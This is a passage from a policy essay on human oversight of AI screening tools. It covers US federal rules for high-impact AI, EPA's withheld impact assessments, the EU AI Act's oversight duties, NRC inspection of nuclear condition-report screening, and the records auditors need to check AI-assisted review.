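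What counts as a principal basis is still debatable. An agency could say that its inspectors choose which sites to visit and that a risk ranking only informs their choice. EPA did not make that argument about its hazardous-waste ranking, which it classes as high-impact.

Agencies must presume that some uses of AI are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, the transport and use of hazardous chemicals, and, in law enforcement, weapon detection and digital forensics. An official can decide that a listed tool does not meet the definition of high-impact, but must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

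The memorandum also covers the harm an AI can do by failing to act. Its account of risk includes an AI that only informs a decision and one that "silently declines to take an action", as a classifier does whenever it leaves a serious case unflagged.

Agencies have seven duties for each high-impact use. The last column of the table shows what the memorandum leaves open for a classifier.

| Duty | What the agency must do | What it can decide for itself |
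|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the tool before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results | What error rate is acceptable |
| Impact assessment | Record the tool's purpose, data, likely effects and costs | Whether to publish the assessment |
| Monitoring | Test the tool and have people review it periodically, where feasible, and watch for changes in the data or its use | Whether to sample unflagged cases |
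| Training | Train and assess the people who act on the output | Whether to assess them with planted cases |
| Oversight | Provide oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | How many wrong answers reviewers should catch |
| Appeals | Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | When an appeal is appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say | How much weight to give the comments |

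Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were doing all this. They must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a duty if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, publish a summary, and recertify the waiver every year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the officer certifies them, although agencies should still follow the practices where they can. EPA describes BriefCam, its video-search tool for criminal investigators, as a pilot.

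These duties are sensible, and an agency that took them seriously could use them to justify most of the tests described so far. For instance, "assessment" of operators could mean planting wrong labels in their queue, though it could also mean a short quiz at the end of a training course.

The right of appeal mostly helps with false alarms. A company that EPA inspects and fines can contest the fine. A family living beside a leaking site that the software ranked near the bottom has no decision to appeal and probably doesn't know a ranking exists. To protect the family, somebody has to look for hazards the software missed without waiting for a complaint.

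The memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. It does not bind nuclear plants, school districts or the state environmental agencies that inspect many of the same sites as EPA. A federal police force using gun-detection software would have to presume it was high-impact, but these rules do not require Baltimore County's schools to complete an impact assessment to run the same software.

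### EPA's withheld assessments

Every impact assessment needs an independent review, but the reviewer works inside the agency and the only condition is having taken no part in developing the tool. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. Agencies must publish their AI inventories and compliance plans, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments.

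On 5 March 2026, PEER and the Free Information Group asked EPA under the Freedom of Information Act for records about AI in chemical assessments, including any screening tools used for seven chemicals. PEER says EPA found only two kinds of matching records, the AI inventory it had already published and its final impact assessments for high-impact tools, and withheld the impact assessments under the deliberative process privilege. The groups announced in September 2026 that they were appealing.

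That privilege lets agencies keep internal advice and drafts private so that staff can speak freely before a decision. EPA has an argument for withholding its impact assessments, because an agency completes them before it deploys a tool, and reviewers might be less candid if their comments would become public. But these assessments are final, and an official has to sign each one to accept the risk, so they look more like records of a decision than discussions leading up to it. Much of their content should also be factual, such as test results and descriptions of the data, and US law generally requires agencies to release facts that they can reasonably separate from protected advice.

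EPA also told the groups that it had no records in 13 other categories covering general AI rules and its use of AI. This is surprising because EPA had published an AI compliance plan and an AI strategy in October 2025, but the wording of the groups' request may not have covered those documents.

The assessments could answer some of the open questions about the hazardous-waste ranking, such as how many severe violators it ranks too low for anyone to visit. An assessment has to compare a tool with the agency's existing process and support the expected benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis. If EPA has ever estimated how many of these violators the model misses, the estimate should appear in the assessment, and otherwise the public would learn that EPA has never made one.

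An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", so anyone looking for later records now needs to search for the new terms too. For example, EPA's *Super Intelligence Compliance Plan & Strategy* refers to "high-impact SI systems" when it summarises M-25-21. NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, and Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new name should therefore not change anybody's duties.

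### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to companies as well as public bodies. It divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from faces or other physical features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This lowers the risk of acting on a false match but raises the risk of missing a true one. In the 10,000-report example, requiring agreement from two reviewers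 instead of relying on one cut recall from 86% to 77%.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months.

Few of the environmental systems described so far seem to count as high-risk. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Software that monitors water pressure to protect a supply network clearly qualifies. The list has no category for environmental monitoring, so a methane or deforestation classifier would probably fall outside it, as would software that ranks scientific studies. Screening software at a nuclear plant is harder to classify because it helps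 keep an electricity supplier safe but only sorts reports about equipment, without controlling the equipment itself.

The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date. AI built into products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply.

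That is a fair reason for a delay, because "effectively" in Article 14 means little until someone specifies how to measure it. A standard could require providers to test whether reviewers catch wrong outputs at a realistic base rate. If it requires only a stop button and a page of warnings, the extra 16 months will have achieved very little.

### The argument against oversight mandates

Some scholars think laws of this kind do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

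Human review can give false reassurance. Suppose a classifier flags 160 of 200 serious reports, and an agency decides that missing 40 is too many. The vendor offers to have a person check every flag, and the agency accepts. If the reviewer confirms 90% of those 160 reports, the agency will act on only 144. It will have met a demand for human oversight, but it will miss 56 serious reports instead of 40.

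*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticizes the Act's requirement that providers enable awareness of automation bias. It argues that the bias also comes from the system's design and working conditions, which awareness doesn't change. The largest of Vicente and Matute's experiments supports this criticism, since the warning barely helped people while they were using the AI. A provider could meet the Act's requirement with a similarly ineffective warning.

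Green's first claim is too broad. The clinicians who examined knee scans and the radiologists in Sweden's breast-screening trial did better with AI, so people can work well with a classifier under some arrangements. The second claim is stronger, because a law that only requires a person to be present doesn't distinguish between these arrangements. A reviewer with 15 seconds for each case would satisfy it, and so would one with an hour and the power to stop a reactor restart.

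The best reply is to make the duty depend on measured results. Green's proposal would partly do this by requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works and submit it to public review before they adopt an algorithm. The blind test at Ringhals and the video checks on British Columbia's fishing logbooks are working precedents.

For condition reports, a regulator could require plants to show that their screeners catch more than half of planted misses. To allow for luck, the lower end of the 95% interval would have to be above 50%. With 40 planted misses, screeners would have to catch at least 27 (67.5%). With 400, they could pass by catching 220 (55%), because a larger test leaves less to chance. Plants would therefore have a reason to test more. The right minimum would depend on the potential harm, and half would be far too low for reports about safety valves.

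A plant that writes its own test cases under such a rule has a reason to make them easy, so the regulator or another outside body should write at least some of them. Screeners might also be more alert during the test period. Test cases measure only how well people catch errors in the reports they see, so a plant whose software closes most reports unread could pass easily. The rule would also need to require a random audit of the closed reports. Even with these weaknesses, the public would learn more from a measured minimum than from a statement that a person is in the loop.

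### How the nuclear regulator inspects report screening

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already checks how US nuclear plants handle condition reports. It inspects every plant's corrective action programme under inspection procedure 71152, looking at whether the plant notices problems, prioritises them correctly, finds their causes and fixes them. The NRC revised the procedure twice in 2026.

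NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2023) set out the earlier version of the inspection procedure, which took effect in January 2024. A team visited each site every two years, and other inspectors followed up selected issues every year. In February 2026, NRC staff proposed ending the team visits and moving their content into the yearly follow-ups. King (2026) explains the proposal in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure, more than under any other. Twelve of these were "white", the second-lowest of four levels of safety significance, and none of the 12 came from a team visit.

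That count alone can't show whether the teams are worth their cost. If the teams had made 100 of the 972 findings, and each had the average 1.2% chance of being white, there would be a 29% chance that none was white. If they had made 300, the chance would be about 2%, and the staff's case would be much stronger. A visit may also lead a plant to correct problems beforehand, and those problems would never appear as findings.

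The commissioners kept the team. Their instructions, which Obadina and Siwy quote in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, were to send it every three years, reduce it by two people and have it look only at corrective action programmes. The planned visit took 105 to 121 hours. In September, NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) shortened the visit again so that a team could finish in a week. The current rules are in NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026).

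| | Version in force from January 2024 | Version in force from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team visit | Every two years | Every three years |
| Inspection hours for each visit | 212–288 | 64–81 |
| Issues followed up each year | 4–8 | 7–9 |
| Hours a year for the follow-ups (site with two reactors) | 64–84 | 90–110 |

At a site with two reactors, these two parts of the procedure have fallen from about 200 hours a year to about 125, using the middle of each range. The yearly follow-ups grew, offsetting some of the lost team time. Twice a year, inspectors also still look for trends across many reports.

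Inspectors used to review a plant's own audits and self-assessments during the team visit, but that review is now optional and takes place in the yearly follow-ups. If a plant audits its screening software, the results would probably be in one of those self-assessments, so an inspector may now be less likely to read them.

The 2026 procedure does not mention AI, machine learning or automated screening, but it still applies to plants that use them. Inspectors have to judge whether the plant classified its problems according to its own procedures and gave each one a suitable priority. A wrong priority counts against the plant whether a committee or a program assigned it. Because inspectors judge the results, the NRC need not rewrite the procedure for every new kind of software. But the procedure does not prompt inspectors to ask what threshold the software uses or which reports did not go to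 the committee.

The way inspectors choose cases makes this more serious. The procedure directs them to high-risk safety issues, such as equipment failures, events the plant had to report and earlier violations. This uses limited time well, but a report that software wrongly closed as minor is unlikely to be selected until something breaks. Inspectors can ask for lists of all reports since the last visit and may look at ones the plant has already dealt with. At least two resident inspectors also work at each site and routinely review its corrective action records, so they have a better chance of noticing a mistake than a team that visits for one week.

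A team that read closed reports itself would probably find few of the misses, if any. In the 10,000-report example, there would be 26,490 unflagged reports over three years, 30 of them serious. If the inspectors did nothing else for 72 hours and took five minutes per report, they would read 864 and have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 30. If they could spend only a quarter of that time reading, the chance would fall to 22%.

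The revision was part of a much larger reduction. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that the commissioners' vote of 25 March 2026, together with related changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%. King defends the cut by arguing that plants have become safer since 2000. Events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60%, and unplanned reactor shutdowns have roughly halved.

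The improvement is real, but King's figures run only to 2024, and people screened nearly all condition reports for most of that time. The figures are therefore weak evidence about plants where software closes a growing share of the reports, though they are good evidence about plants with screening committees. The NRC could reasonably ask each plant what share its software closes before relying on the trend.

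Small screening errors may also become harder for outsiders to see, because the NRC is raising the threshold for documenting findings of very low safety significance. Plants must still correct every violation. Inspectors may record minor problems in their twice-yearly trend reviews, so they could still report a series of wrongly closed reports there if they recognised the pattern.

### The records an auditor needs

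An inspector with a few days on site has to rely mainly on the plant's own checks, so needs records that show whether those checks were sound. The data that EPRI tells plants to store for each automated report cover only the software's decision. An auditor examining the human review also needs to know what the reviewer saw, decided and changed. The table shows what a complete record might contain for one invented report about a worn valve.

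| Record | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Why a person saw it | Random audit sample, one report in 20 | Whether the case can count towards an estimate of misses |
| Input to the model | The description, but not the new summary field | Whether the software received all the relevant text |
| Model version | Version 7, in use since 2 February | Whether the current model would make the same mistake |
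| AI's answer and score | "Not serious", with a 3% chance of being serious | Whether the score was calibrated |
| Threshold | Flag at 4% or above | Whether a small change would have flagged the report |
| Reviewer's first answer | "Serious", with the AI's answer hidden | Whether the judgement was independent |
| Time | Opened at 9:40, decided at 9:45 | Whether the reviewer had time to read the report |
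| Final decision and action | "Serious"; work order issued the next day | Whether the correction reached the people who had to act |
| Later correction | Valve replaced in May; wear confirmed | Whether the final decision was right |

Organisations often summarise human review by its override rate, the share of the AI's answers that reviewers change. An auditor cannot tell from this rate alone whether review reduces errors. Suppose two plants each have 10,000 AI labels, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers at each plant change 150, or 1.5%. At the first plant, all 150 changes correct a wrong label, so 50 wrong labels remain. At the second, 50 changes correct a wrong label and 100 make a correct label wrong, so there are 250 wrong labels, 50 more than before review. To tell the plants apart, an auditor has to check the changed labels against reliable answers. To estimate how many errors remain,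 the auditor also has to check a sample of the unchanged labels.

A minimum override rate would be worse than none. Reviewers required to change 2% of labels could meet the target by upgrading harmless reports near the threshold, which is easy to defend but finds none of the hazards the AI missed. Review times can also be gamed. A four-second decision on a long report is good evidence that nobody read it, but a reviewer can leave a report open for five minutes while doing something else.

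Plants need to keep these records for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. NRC teams visit every three years and look back at least five years for some slow problems, such as corroding pipes. If a plant had deleted the score and threshold for a report it closed in the first year of the period under review, the team could see that the decision was wrong but not whether the software, the threshold or a reviewer caused the error. M-25-21 is even vaguer, asking agencies to make their monitoring traceable "where possible".

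With complete records, one inspector could do a useful check in about two days. Software can confirm in minutes that the plant drew its audit sample at random and left nothing out, and can rerun the stored model on the stored inputs to check that it reproduces the recorded scores. The inspector could then spend eight hours rereading about 96 of the sampled reports, starting with those where the plant's auditors disagreed with the AI or with each other. The remaining time could go to planted cases that the NRC had written and sent months earlier to the plant's quality staff, who had agreed not to tell the screeners. The inspector would compare the screeners' answers with the NRC's and follow each correction to see whether it would have led to a repair.
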